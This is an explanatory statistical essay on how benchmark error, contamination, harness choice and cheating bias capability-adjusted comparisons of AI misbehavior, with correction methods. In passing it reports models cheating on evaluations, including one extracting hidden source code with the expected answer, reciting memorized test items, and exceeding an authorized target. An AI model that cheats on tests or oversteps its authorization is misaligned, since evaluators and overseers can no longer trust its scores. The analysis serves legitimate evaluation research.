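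So many errors can have little effect on the order of the models because some of them affect every model equally. If a key is wrong and no model gives the answer it marks as correct, every model loses the same point. The benchmark then has the reliability of a shorter test that contains only the sound questions. If 40% of the questions on GPQA Diamond had this defect, the reliability of 0.57 in the second row of the table would fall to 0.44, but the errors would not favor any model.

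*From Small to Large* (2026) found the same pattern in a medical benchmark. A language model audited the answer keys of 612 questions, and a second review upheld 125 of its objections. Dropping the questions with upheld objections raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two tied models separated slightly in score.

Other faults affect some models more than others. If a question's answer key is wrong, a strong model may find the correct answer and be marked wrong, while a weak one guesses and sometimes matches the key. The strong model then loses more points, so the error depends on capability. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models converge on an answer other than the key, and found six among 165 GPQA Diamond questions. This doesn't prove that the six keys are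 wrong, since GPQA's incorrect options were written to be tempting.

Automatic graders cause uneven errors too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes graders that mark a correct answer wrong because its format differs from the answer key's. This penalizes models that tend to use a different format from the key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 apparent failures on three physics benchmarks and attributed 148 of them to the benchmark or its grader. After they corrected the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% and Claude Fable 5's rose from 47.0% to 75.7%. The gap between the two models grew from 0.3 to 3 points, which could be chance or a real difference that the faulty questions had hidden.

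Some tests in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public software tasks, fail correct work because they demand details that the task never mentions, while others pass incomplete work because they check too little. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the public tasks. An automated pipeline with a researcher's final check found 27.4% of them broken, and human software engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

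Models evidently pass some of the broken tasks, so these are not all dead questions like those in FrontierMath. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, but a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only about 70%. So at least 10 of those 80 points come from tasks that OpenAI judged broken.

How a model passes such a task matters for the adjustment. If it passes because the test is lax, and all models benefit about equally, the error is close to random. But if it guesses an unstated detail because it saw the original code in training, the error depends on the developer's training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Error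 from such copying is far from classical because it depends on a kind of misbehavior.

### Near the ceiling

In October 2026, the best GPQA Diamond score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page was 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%, two questions behind. In September, the top five models on the *GPQA Diamond* page of Vals AI, another testing company, scored between 93.9% and 95.5%, a spread of three questions. The standard deviation of those five scores is 0.6 points, while the binomial standard error of each score is about 1.5 points. Even if half of the error variance is shared across models, the scores show no detectable true differences. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark.

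A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures this by comparing the range of the top models' scores with the standard error of a difference. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of the study's 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Saturation was only slightly less common among newer benchmarks, at 43% of those less than two years old compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

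The standard error itself shrinks near the top, from 3.5 points at 60% to 1.4 at 96%, which looks like an improvement. But what the analyst needs is capability, and the curve that connects capability to score flattens as it approaches 100%. A common model for it is the logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(C − d))

where d is the capability at which a model gets half the questions right. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p). Around 60%, a unit of capability is worth 24 points of score. Around 96%, it is worth less than 4. A one-point error in the score therefore corresponds to 0.04 units of capability at 60% and to 0.26 units at 96%. Put the full standard errors through the same conversion and they come to 0.15 and 0.36 units. So although the error in the score is two and a half times smaller near the ceiling, the error in capability is two and a half times larger.

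The flattening also causes a bias separate from random error. Suppose each unit of capability adds 10 points of misbehavior, and the analyst estimates the slope mainly from models that score around 60%. In that range, a unit of capability adds about 24 points to the score, so the estimated slope is about 0.42 points of misbehavior per point of score. If two developers' models score 90% and 96%, they are almost a full unit apart on the logistic curve, which accounts for 9.8 points of misbehavior. The adjustment removes only 6 × 0.42, or 2.5 points. The other 7.3 points remain and look like a difference in disposition.

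Unlike classical error, a ceiling also shrinks the difference between the groups' mean scores, so the formula β(1 − λ)Δ can badly understate the leak when one group is near the top. If both groups are at the ceiling but still differ in capability, their scores are the same and the adjustment removes none of the effect of that difference.

GPQA Diamond may be close to this point. Strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key on six of the 165 questions, or 3.6%, and GPT-6 Astra's score is 3.7 points short of 100%. The similarity may be a coincidence, but if the remaining errors are mostly cases where the model disagrees with the key, a better model can't score much higher.

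Converting scores to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), straightens the logistic curve, so the gap between the 90% and 96% models better reflects their difference in ability, but it doesn't reduce the noise. A model at 96% has missed about eight questions, and one more correct answer raises its log odds by 0.14, compared with 0.02 for a model at 60%.

Harder benchmarks are less saturated, but they are often small. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a recent test of command-line work, has 66 tasks, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems. At 50% accuracy, their binomial standard errors are 6.2 and 7.6 points. If the true standard deviation were 14 points, their reliabilities would be 0.84 and 0.77. If it were 4 points, the reliabilities would be 0.30 and 0.22, well below the 0.57 for GPQA Diamond with the same true standard deviation and 60% accuracy.

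## What do contamination and other systematic errors do to the adjustment?

Random error in a benchmark always leaves part of the capability effect in the comparison. Systematic error can make the adjustment remove too little of that effect, too much or, by chance, the right amount, depending on which models' scores it raises.

Suppose one developer's models saw some of the test questions in training, which raises all their scores by the same amount, δ. If G is 1 for that developer's models, the score becomes

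W = C + U + δG

A constant added to every score in a group moves the group's points sideways without changing their spread, so the slope within groups is still λβ. But the groups' mean scores now differ by Δ + δ instead of Δ, and the regression multiplies the slope by that difference:

estimated gap = (γ + βΔ) − λβ(Δ + δ) = γ + β(1 − λ)Δ − βλδ

In the example of two developers with the same disposition, a capability gap of 1.5 units and a within-group reliability of 0.64, the false gap was 5.5 points. If the more capable developer's scores are inflated by 0.3 units, the adjustment removes another 1.9 points (10 × 0.64 × 0.3), and the false gap falls to 3.5. The two errors cancel when the inflation is about 0.86 units. Above that, the false gap changes sign, and the more capable developer's models look better behaved than they are. If the less capable developer's scores are inflated by 0.3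 units instead, δ is −0.3 and the false gap grows to 7.4.

A unit here is one standard deviation of true capability across the panel. Among the eight leading models that Epoch AI tested on GPQA Diamond, one unit was about 11.5 points, so 0.3 units would be 3 or 4 points and 0.86 units would be about 10.

The table shows the direction of the bias for different signs, with a slope of plus or minus 10 points, an inflation of 0.3 and the reliability kept at 0.64. It leaves out negative values of Δ because swapping the group labels turns them into one of the cases shown.

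| β | Δ | δ | Random error pushes the gap | Inflation pushes the gap | False gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | up | down | +3.5 |
| + | + | − | up | up | +7.4 |
| − | + | + | down | up | −3.5 |
| − | + | − | down | down | −7.4 |
| + | 0 | + | neither way | down | −1.9 |
| − | 0 | + | neither way | up | +1.9 |

In the first and third rows the two errors oppose each other, so the sign of the result depends on their sizes.

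When scores are inflated, the adjusted gap no longer has to lie between the raw gap and the true gap. It can overshoot the true gap, as above. If inflation raises the less capable developer's average score above the other developer's, the adjusted gap is larger than the raw gap, and the analyst would have done better not to adjust.

A more reliable benchmark can also make the false gap larger, because λ multiplies the inflation term. With an inflation of 0.3 in the more capable group, the false gap is zero at a reliability of 0.83 and −3 points at a reliability of 1. Rerunning the benchmark many times to average out the noise may therefore move the estimate away from the truth.

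If the error depends on capability itself, the slope can go wrong in either direction too. For a regression with one explanatory variable, Thurow (2025), in *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel*, gives the factor that multiplies the true slope. In the notation used here it is

(variance of C + covariance of C and U) / (variance of C + variance of U + 2 × covariance of C and U)

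With a covariance of zero, this equals λ. With a negative covariance it can exceed 1, or be negative if the errors are large enough. Thurow compared the earnings people reported in a German survey with their employers' social security records. The reporting errors were correlated with true earnings, although the reliability ratios were above 0.94. There are no such records of a model's capability to check its benchmark scores against.

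### Training on the test

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. The 2024 GSM1k study looked for it by writing new problems in the style of GSM8K, since a model that has memorized the old problems should do worse on the new ones. MaxxBench, a recent variant of this method, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a replication in which scores on the changed tasks fell by 13.3 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 15.8 points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

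Both drops are large, though this may be because the changed tasks are harder. Only the difference between the drops matters for the adjustment. That difference is 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance with 89 tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) provides more direct evidence of memorization. In February, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. Some tests import a function by a name that isn't in the task description, and others check for fixes that the description leaves out.

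That makes about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, that a model can hardly pass on skill alone but can pass if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled which release had added a parameter that the hidden tests required. If all 31 passes came from memory, memory would account for 6.2 points of its score.

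OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reproduced the original fix or the exact task text in some cases. So all three developers' scores are suspect, but the audit doesn't estimate how much contamination raised each one's scores, and δ depends on the difference between those increases.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives a contamination figure for each developer. It tested four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) on 20 benchmarks. Each model saw a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. Baidu's model copied one HumanEval solution along with a typo in the task description. The study counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference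 answer, then recomputed each score with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | Developer | Average score | With leaked questions marked wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |

Baidu's model drops from first place to last. Subtracting two of these losses to get δ, which would give 15 points for Baidu against DeepSeek, ignores that a model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K, Baidu's model recited 80.1% of the questions, and marking those wrong cuts its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. Those 17.2 points come from the 19.9% of questions it did not recite, so it got about 86% of those right. If it would have done equally well on the recited questions without having seen them,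 the inflation is about 5 points, not 74. That estimate may be too low, since the model could have memorized questions that it didn't reproduce word for word. The data don't narrow the range between 5 and 74 points.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) explains why the share of leaked questions differs from the inflation in the score. Inflation also depends on how the exposure affects the model and on the benchmark's headroom, the room left for the score to rise. Suppose two developers train on the same half of a test and their models memorize it perfectly. A model that would have scored 90% rises to about 95%, and one that would have scored 60% rises to about 80%, so the same exposure shrinks the difference between them from 30 points to 15. When the weaker group gains more, as it does here, random error and inflation push the estimate in the same direction.

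An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) roughly fits this. A 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on the test questions of six benchmarks averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after clean training. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a short mathematics competition, rose from 21.7% to 40.0%. On another competition, where the cleanly trained model already scored 77.5%, contamination did not raise the score.

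Xiao and Cheng (2026) provide the best evidence that contamination is mostly harmless to comparisons, in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They compared 47 public models' scores on the original questions of four benchmarks with their scores on paraphrases of those questions. To check the method, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. It showed an average inflation of 18.7 points for those models and none for models trained only on the legitimate training questions.

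Among the public models, the rankings on original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997. A second check confirmed model-specific inflation in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest inflation was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

However, a high rank correlation does not rule out a large error in the adjusted comparison, because contamination can distort that comparison badly while leaving the leaderboard in nearly the same order. Xiao and Cheng also simulated contamination in half of the models on half of the questions, and the rank correlation fell below 0.97 only after they added about 16 points on those questions, or roughly 8 points on the whole test. If the affected models all came from one developer, and the panel were as spread out as Epoch AI's eight models on GPQA Diamond, δ would be about 0.7 units and the adjusted gap in the example would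 move by 4.4 points.

The inflation Xiao and Cheng actually observed was smaller, with a median of zero and 95% of cases at or below 3.5 points. However, they studied older models, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and they warn that the method can miss contamination in reasoning models.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared capability estimates from benchmarks that developers optimize for with estimates from other benchmarks. The optimized benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on the study's own scale, which it calls a small difference. But this is an average over models, so one developer's models could have gained much more.

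Inflation can also vary within a developer. On 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks in the replications reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent rules from the hidden tests that its instructions never gave. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. Suppose half of the more capable developer's models are inflated by 0.6 units and the other half not at all, regardless of capability. The average inflation is still 0.3, but the unevenness adds to the spread of scores and lowers the reliability to 0.60, so the false gap is 4.2 points instead of 3.5.

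### Chosen scores and chosen software

Even without contamination, a developer can inflate its scores by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

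Selecting the highest of several scores turns random error into systematic error. In the two-developer example, the random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 units. If the more capable developer tests five equally good versions with independent errors and publishes the highest score, the expected error in that score is 0.58 units instead of zero. That alone would remove most of the 5.5-point false gap.

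Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Leaked questions would have raised both sets of scores, so the comparison supports the accuracy of the developers' reporting but does not rule out contamination of their training data.

The testing software can affect scores far more. This software, called a harness, passes a benchmark's tasks to the model and returns its answers, and it often controls what the model can remember during a task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, reports a best score of 62.7% for Astra in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden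 reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness and 35.2% in the Standard harness.

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness.

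Controlling for capability with the same mismatched scores could hide a difference in misbehavior. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a test of whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. Suppose, for illustration, that each additional point on ARC-AGI-3 lowers this rate by half a percentage point. With both models scored in the Standard harness, capability would explain about 27 of the 48 percentage points and leave 21. With the mismatched scores, it would explain 46 and leave 2.

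Running every model in the same harness avoids that mistake, but it doesn't guarantee that δ is zero, because a shared harness can suit one developer's models better than another's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official harness understated its models' capabilities because it discarded their private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead of cutting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

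OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the mechanism is plausible because OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between developers and now publishes both scores. For an adjustment, the better harness is probably the one that more closely resembles the harness in the misbehavior test, because an ability that a model cannot use in that test is unlikely to affect its behavior there.

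### When cheating counts toward the score

METR, which tests frontier models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in the same harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

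| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The rule even determines whether Sol ranks below or far above Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which, as The Decoder points out, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

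If the analyst wants to compare how often models cheat, and controls for a score like this one, the control variable contains the outcome. Let κ be the change in score for each percentage point of cheating, so that

W = C + U + κY

and suppose that capability has no effect on cheating at all. The slope within groups should then be zero. Instead it is

b = κ × variance of Y / variance of W

where both variances are those within groups. For a numerical case, keep the two developers 1.5 units apart in capability, and let the more capable one's models cheat 20 points more often. The true adjusted gap is then 20 points, the same as the raw gap. Within each developer, cheating rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and every 10 points of cheating moves the score by 0.5 units.

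If the benchmark counts cheating as success, the estimated slope is 5.3 points per unit and the developers' mean scores differ by 2.5 units, so the adjusted gap is 20 − 13.3 = 6.7 points. If it counts cheating as failure, the slope is −5.3 and the scores differ by 0.5 units, so the adjusted gap is 20 + 2.7 = 22.7 points. The models behave identically in both cases. If the two developers were equally capable, the adjusted gap would be 14.7 points under either rule, because adjusting for the score also partly adjusts for the cheating.

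None of METR's three treatments is correct for every task. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability unless the model could not have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how much a model cheats.

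An index that combines many benchmarks can still contain this error. Epoch AI's composite capability index, for example, includes METR's time horizons and some scores that developers report themselves.

### Failures that both tests share

Many capability benchmarks and misbehavior tests now give the model tools, such as a command line or an email account. To use a tool, the model has to write a request in an exact format. A model that keeps getting the format wrong fails the capability tasks and also can't use the tools to misbehave, such as by sending a blackmail email, so it gets a low capability score and looks safe.

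This can happen even if the model is able in other respects and quite willing to misbehave. Let S be the part of the benchmark's error that comes from skill with the format, and let θ be the number of points that each unit of it adds to the measured misbehavior rate. The covariance between score and misbehavior within groups is then

β × variance of C + θ × variance of S

Suppose that half of the error variance in the two-developer example comes from formatting, that θ is 10, and that capability and developer have no effect on misbehavior. The estimated slope is then 1.8 points per unit instead of zero. If the developers' models are equally good at formatting, the raw gap is zero, and the adjustment creates a gap of −2.7 points in favor of the more capable developer. If the true slope were 10 and θ were 30, the estimated slope would be 11.8, and the adjustment would remove more than the whole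 capability effect, although the benchmark is as noisy as before.

A shared failure can also make θ negative. This would happen with the fine-tuned models of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, whose meaningless short answers often counted as unsafe.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer, and controlled for capability measured by correct answers on benchmarks. This created a related overlap, because the outcome and the control both came from benchmark performance. When their software could not parse an answer, they recorded it separately instead of treating it as an ordinary wrong answer. Misbehavior tests could similarly record refusals, failed attempts and malformed requests separately.

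Contamination and harness effects are easier to correct, at least in principle. Researchers can write new questions, or run all the models in several harnesses, and measure how much each group's scores change, which gives an estimate of δ to subtract. New questions don't help against cheating if the model cheats on those too, and a rerun in the same format reproduces the same formatting failures.

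The regression can't detect either problem because it uses only the total covariance between score and misbehavior. A real capability slope and an error that enters both tests can produce the same covariance. To separate them, the analyst needs to know what a model would have scored if it had worked honestly, or if its tool requests had gone through. For formatting errors, the analyst can find this out by repairing the malformed requests and rerunning the tests. Cheating is harder to remove, because closing one loophole may lead the model to look for another, and a stricter prompt may change how it approaches the task as well as whether it cheats.

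## Can a known amount of error be used to correct the regression?

An analyst who knows how much random error a benchmark score contains can correct the diluted slope. The regression estimates λβ, so dividing its slope by the within-group reliability λ gives β, and the full amount to subtract is β times the capability gap. Several errors-in-variables methods make this correction, and in a simple linear regression they mostly give the same answer. They differ in the information they require and in how well they handle curved relationships and unequal errors.

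None of these corrections removes systematic error. In the contamination example, the more capable developer's scores were 0.3 units too high and the false gap was 3.5 points. Correcting the slope would change the gap to −3 points, because the regression would then multiply the inflated distance between the developers by the full slope.

### Subtracting the error variance

The most direct correction is the method of moments, which the statistician Wayne Fuller developed and popularized. It relies on the fact that random error adds to the variance of the scores but not to their covariance with misbehavior. The analyst first subtracts each group's mean from its models' benchmark scores and misbehavior rates, so that only differences within groups remain. Then

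corrected slope = covariance of W and Y / (variance of W − error variance)

and the corrected gap is the raw gap minus this slope times the difference in mean scores.

In the two-developer example, the within-group covariance is 4.375 and the within-group variance of the scores is 0.6875. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the diluted slope of 6.4. Subtracting the error variance of 0.25 from the score variance leaves 0.4375, the variance of true capability, and raises the slope to 10. The developers' mean scores differ by 1.5 units, so adjusting with the corrected slope removes the entire raw gap of 15 points, including the false gap of 5.5 points that remained with the diluted slope.

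Fuller's version for small samples subtracts slightly less. As Culpepper and Aguinis give it, the analyst multiplies the error variance by 1 − (K + 1)/n before subtracting it, where K is the number of predictors and n is the number of models. With 20 models and the two predictors G and W, the factor is 0.85. In the example, this leaves a false gap of 1.2 points but keeps the denominator further from zero.

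Culpepper and Aguinis tested Fuller's correction on simulated comparisons of two groups, with 100 to 1,000 cases each. Its estimates were off by about 2% of the true effect, and it produced false positives 4.8% of the time, close to the nominal 5%. Lord's 1960 method was similarly accurate, but its standard errors were too large. It detected real effects only 28% of the time, compared with 67% for Fuller's.

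### Entering the wrong reliability

Analysts often have a reliability estimate instead of an error variance, and they divide the diluted slope by that estimate. The next table shows what happens when the estimate is wrong in the example, where the true within-group reliability is 0.64.

| Reliability entered | Corrected slope | Estimated gap (true gap 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 6.4 | 5.5 |
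| 0.80 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.70 | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.64 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 10.6 | −0.9 |
| 0.50 | 12.7 | −4.1 |

The second row uses the pooled reliability, which corrects the gap only partly but is better than no correction. Any value between the true reliability and 1 gives an estimate between the uncorrected gap and the true one. A value below the true reliability overcorrects, and the size of the overcorrection has no upper limit.

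Counsell and Cribbie (2017), in *Using the Errors-in-Variables Method in Two-Group Pretest-Posttest Designs*, simulated corrections that used the wrong reliability, with 50 cases and a true reliability of 0.5. When the groups differed strongly in ability and the true effect was 0.5, ordinary regression was off by 107% of that effect. The corrected estimate was off by 34% if the analyst overstated the reliability by 0.1, and by 149% if they understated it by 0.1. In the printed results for this strong group difference, only understating the reliability did worse than no correction, although Counsell and Cribbie write that errors in both directions often did.

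The correct reliability to use also depends on the formula. Dividing the slope by a reliability requires the within-group reliability. Culpepper and Aguinis use a formula that calculates the error variance by multiplying 1 − λ by the variance of scores in the whole panel, so it requires the pooled reliability. In the example, the pooled reliability is 0.80 and the panel variance is 1.25, which correctly gives an error variance of 0.20 × 1.25 = 0.25. An analyst who entered the within-group reliability of 0.64 would subtract about 0.45 and report a gap of about −13 points. Starting from the error variance avoids this confusion, because it is 0.25 both within groups and across the panel.

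### Replacing each score with an estimate of capability

Regression calibration corrects the scores before the regression instead of correcting the slope afterwards. The analyst replaces each model's score with its expected true capability, given the score and the group:

expected C = group mean + λ × (W − group mean)

where λ is the within-group reliability. The analyst then regresses misbehavior on G and these new values in the usual way.

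The regression now uses +0.27 and −0.27 for the two matched models that both scored 0. The slope on the new values is 10, the group means still differ by 1.5, and the estimated gap is zero, as with the method of moments.

The calculation has to pull each score toward the mean of its own group. If the analyst instead uses the pooled reliability of 0.80 to pull every score toward the mean of the whole panel, this only changes the units of the scores. Every distance between models shrinks to 80% of what it was, so the difference between the developers' means falls from 1.5 to 1.2 units, and the slope rises from 6.4 to 8.0 to compensate. The product of the slope and that difference stays the same, so the false gap is still 5.5 points.

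### When some scores are noisier than others

Real scores differ in their error variance, unlike the scores considered so far. On GPQA Diamond, the standard error in units of capability was 0.15 for a model at 60% accuracy and 0.36 for one at 96%. Error variance also differs when models are rerun different numbers of times.

The method of moments needs only the average error variance. If half of the models in each group score near 60% and half near 96%, their squared standard errors average 0.076. The analyst subtracts 0.076 from the within-group variance of the log-odds scores.

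Education researchers have the same problem when they compare schools or teaching programs and control for students' earlier test scores. Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014), in *Correcting for Test Score Measurement Error in ANCOVA Models*, say that the error in those scores is typically large, that it varies from student to student, and that analysts regularly overlook it. Test publishers often report a separate standard error for each level of score. Lockwood and McCaffrey extended several corrections to use these standard errors, and the extended corrections worked better than simpler alternatives in simulations and in data from a large suburban school district. Benchmark users can compute equivalent standard errors from question-level results.

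Empirical Bayes shrinkage, a popular shortcut for correcting a regression, causes problems when some estimates have more error than others. Economists who estimate how much individual teachers raise test scores usually shrink each noisy estimate toward the average, and they shrink the noisiest estimates most. This gives better guesses about individual teachers, and many researchers believed that using the shrunken estimates as a predictor also removes the dilution from a regression.

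Chen, Gu and Kwon (2025), in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, showed that shrinkage corrects the regression only in special cases. In one, all the errors have the same variance. In a regression without groups, shrinkage then multiplies every score by the same reliability, which corrects the slope. In the other main case, the size of the error is unrelated to both the true trait and the outcome. If teachers with noisier scores also tend to have different outcomes for some other reason, the predictor partly reflects that difference, because noisier scores are shrunk more.

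In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, based on data for 10,058 American neighborhoods, the size of the error had only a quarter as much influence on the outcome as the trait did. Even so, the mean squared error of the shrinkage estimate was about 78 times that of the method of moments. The difference between the methods was smaller on real data. They studied whether the leniency of 4,615 patent examiners predicts how often other patents cite the ones they grant. With one measure of leniency, the slope was 2.9 without correction, 5.7 with shrinkage and 4.3 with the method of moments. With another measure, the two corrections gave nearly the same slope.

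Capability scores are unlikely to fall under the second exception, because the size of the error depends on accuracy, which depends on capability. In log odds, shrinkage would pull the strongest models most strongly toward the average, because their scores are the noisiest. Comparing groups adds the problem from the previous section, because shrinking scores toward the panel mean leaves the false gap in place even when all errors are equal.

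Every correction also assumes that a model's measurement error is unrelated to its misbehavior and its group once true capability is accounted for. Lockwood and McCaffrey (2019), in *Impact Evaluation Using Analysis of Covariance With Error-Prone Covariates That Violate Surrogacy*, warn that this assumption, called surrogacy, may fail in practice. It fails when cheating counts toward the benchmark score or when the analyst defines the groups by that score. For example, if an analyst compares "frontier" models, defined as those above 80% on GPQA Diamond, with the rest, the models just above the line got there partly by luck, so error and group are related. Because the score alone decides the group, ordinary regression has no bias here if the relationship between score and misbehavior is linear, and correcting the slope would create a false gap between the groups.

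### Adding more noise and working backwards

Misbehavior rates near 0% or 100% don't follow a straight line, so an analyst may prefer logistic regression, for which the simple formula is only approximate. Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), a method by Cook and Stefanski, works with almost any analysis that a computer can repeat. The analyst adds increasing amounts of noise to the scores, records how the estimate changes, and extends the trend back to zero measurement error.

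1. Run the analysis with the actual scores.
2. Add random noise to every score, with a variance equal to half the benchmark's error variance. Rerun the analysis. Repeat this many times and average the estimates.
3. Do the same with larger amounts of noise.
4. Fit a curve to the estimates and read off its value at an error variance of zero.

In the two-developer example, apart from chance, the estimates would be:

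| Total error variance, relative to the actual score's | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 |
| 1.5 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 8.0 |
| 2.5 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 9.5 |

The last step is weak because its result depends on the curve chosen. A straight line through these five points gives a gap of 3.8 at zero error, and a quadratic curve, a common choice, gives 1.9. Only a curve with the shape of the dilution formula, a constant minus a fraction with the error variance in its denominator, gives the true value of zero. SIMEX with a quadratic curve therefore tends to correct too little when reliability is low.

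If the error variance differs between models, the analyst can add noise in proportion to each model's variance. The shape of the error distribution also matters. *Debiased inference in error-in-variable problems with non-Gaussian measurement error* (Woolsey and Huang, 2025) points out that SIMEX and several other well-known corrections were first developed for normally distributed errors, and that skewed errors are common in some fields. Errors are skewed near a benchmark's ceiling, because a model whose true score is 96% can score at most 4 points too high but can score more than 4 points too low.

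Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, applied SIMEX to a language model's ratings of 16,940 interview answers to find which features of an answer predict how much it contributes to a study's findings. They based the amount of added noise on a measure of agreement between raters. The correction reduced the number of significant predictors from seven of ten features to four. The coefficient for relevance to the research question rose from 0.92 to 1.32, while the one for spontaneity fell from 0.093 to 0.002.

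The fall in the coefficient for spontaneity is the more interesting change, because dilution alone would have made that coefficient too small. It probably included part of the effect of relevance, which the ratings measured with error. The coefficient for a developer's name includes part of the effect of capability in the same way. The exact figures deserve some caution because the ratings went from 1 to 3, so their errors can't be normal, and because agreement between raters is not quite the same as reliability.

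### Correcting a partial correlation

A partial correlation between two safety measures, X and Y, with a benchmark W as the control needs a different formula. Dividing every product or square of correlations with W by the reliability gives

(r_XY − r_XW × r_YW / λ) / √((1 − r_XW² / λ)(1 − r_YW² / λ))

where r_XY is the correlation between the two safety measures and the other two are their correlations with the benchmark. Here λ is the reliability across the whole panel, even if X is a group label.

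In the earlier example of two safety measures that have only capability in common, the ordinary partial correlation was a false 0.22 when the benchmark's reliability was 0.7. At that reliability, each measure correlates 0.586 with the benchmark. The numerator of the corrected formula subtracts 0.586² / 0.7, which is 0.49, from the correlation between the two measures, which is also 0.49. The corrected partial correlation is therefore zero.

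This formula is even more sensitive to a wrong reliability than the slope correction, because its denominator also shrinks as λ falls. A reliability of 0.9 gives a partial correlation of 0.18, 0.6 gives −0.19, and 0.5 gives −0.62, which an analyst could mistake for evidence that the two safety measures conflict. Below 0.34, the terms under the root become negative and the result is impossible. This provides a simple check on the reliability, because if the errors are random, a benchmark's reliability can't be lower than its squared correlation with any other measure, except by chance. Wang and colleagues computed their partial correlations from ranks, for which the correction is only approximate.

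### Where the reliability figure comes from

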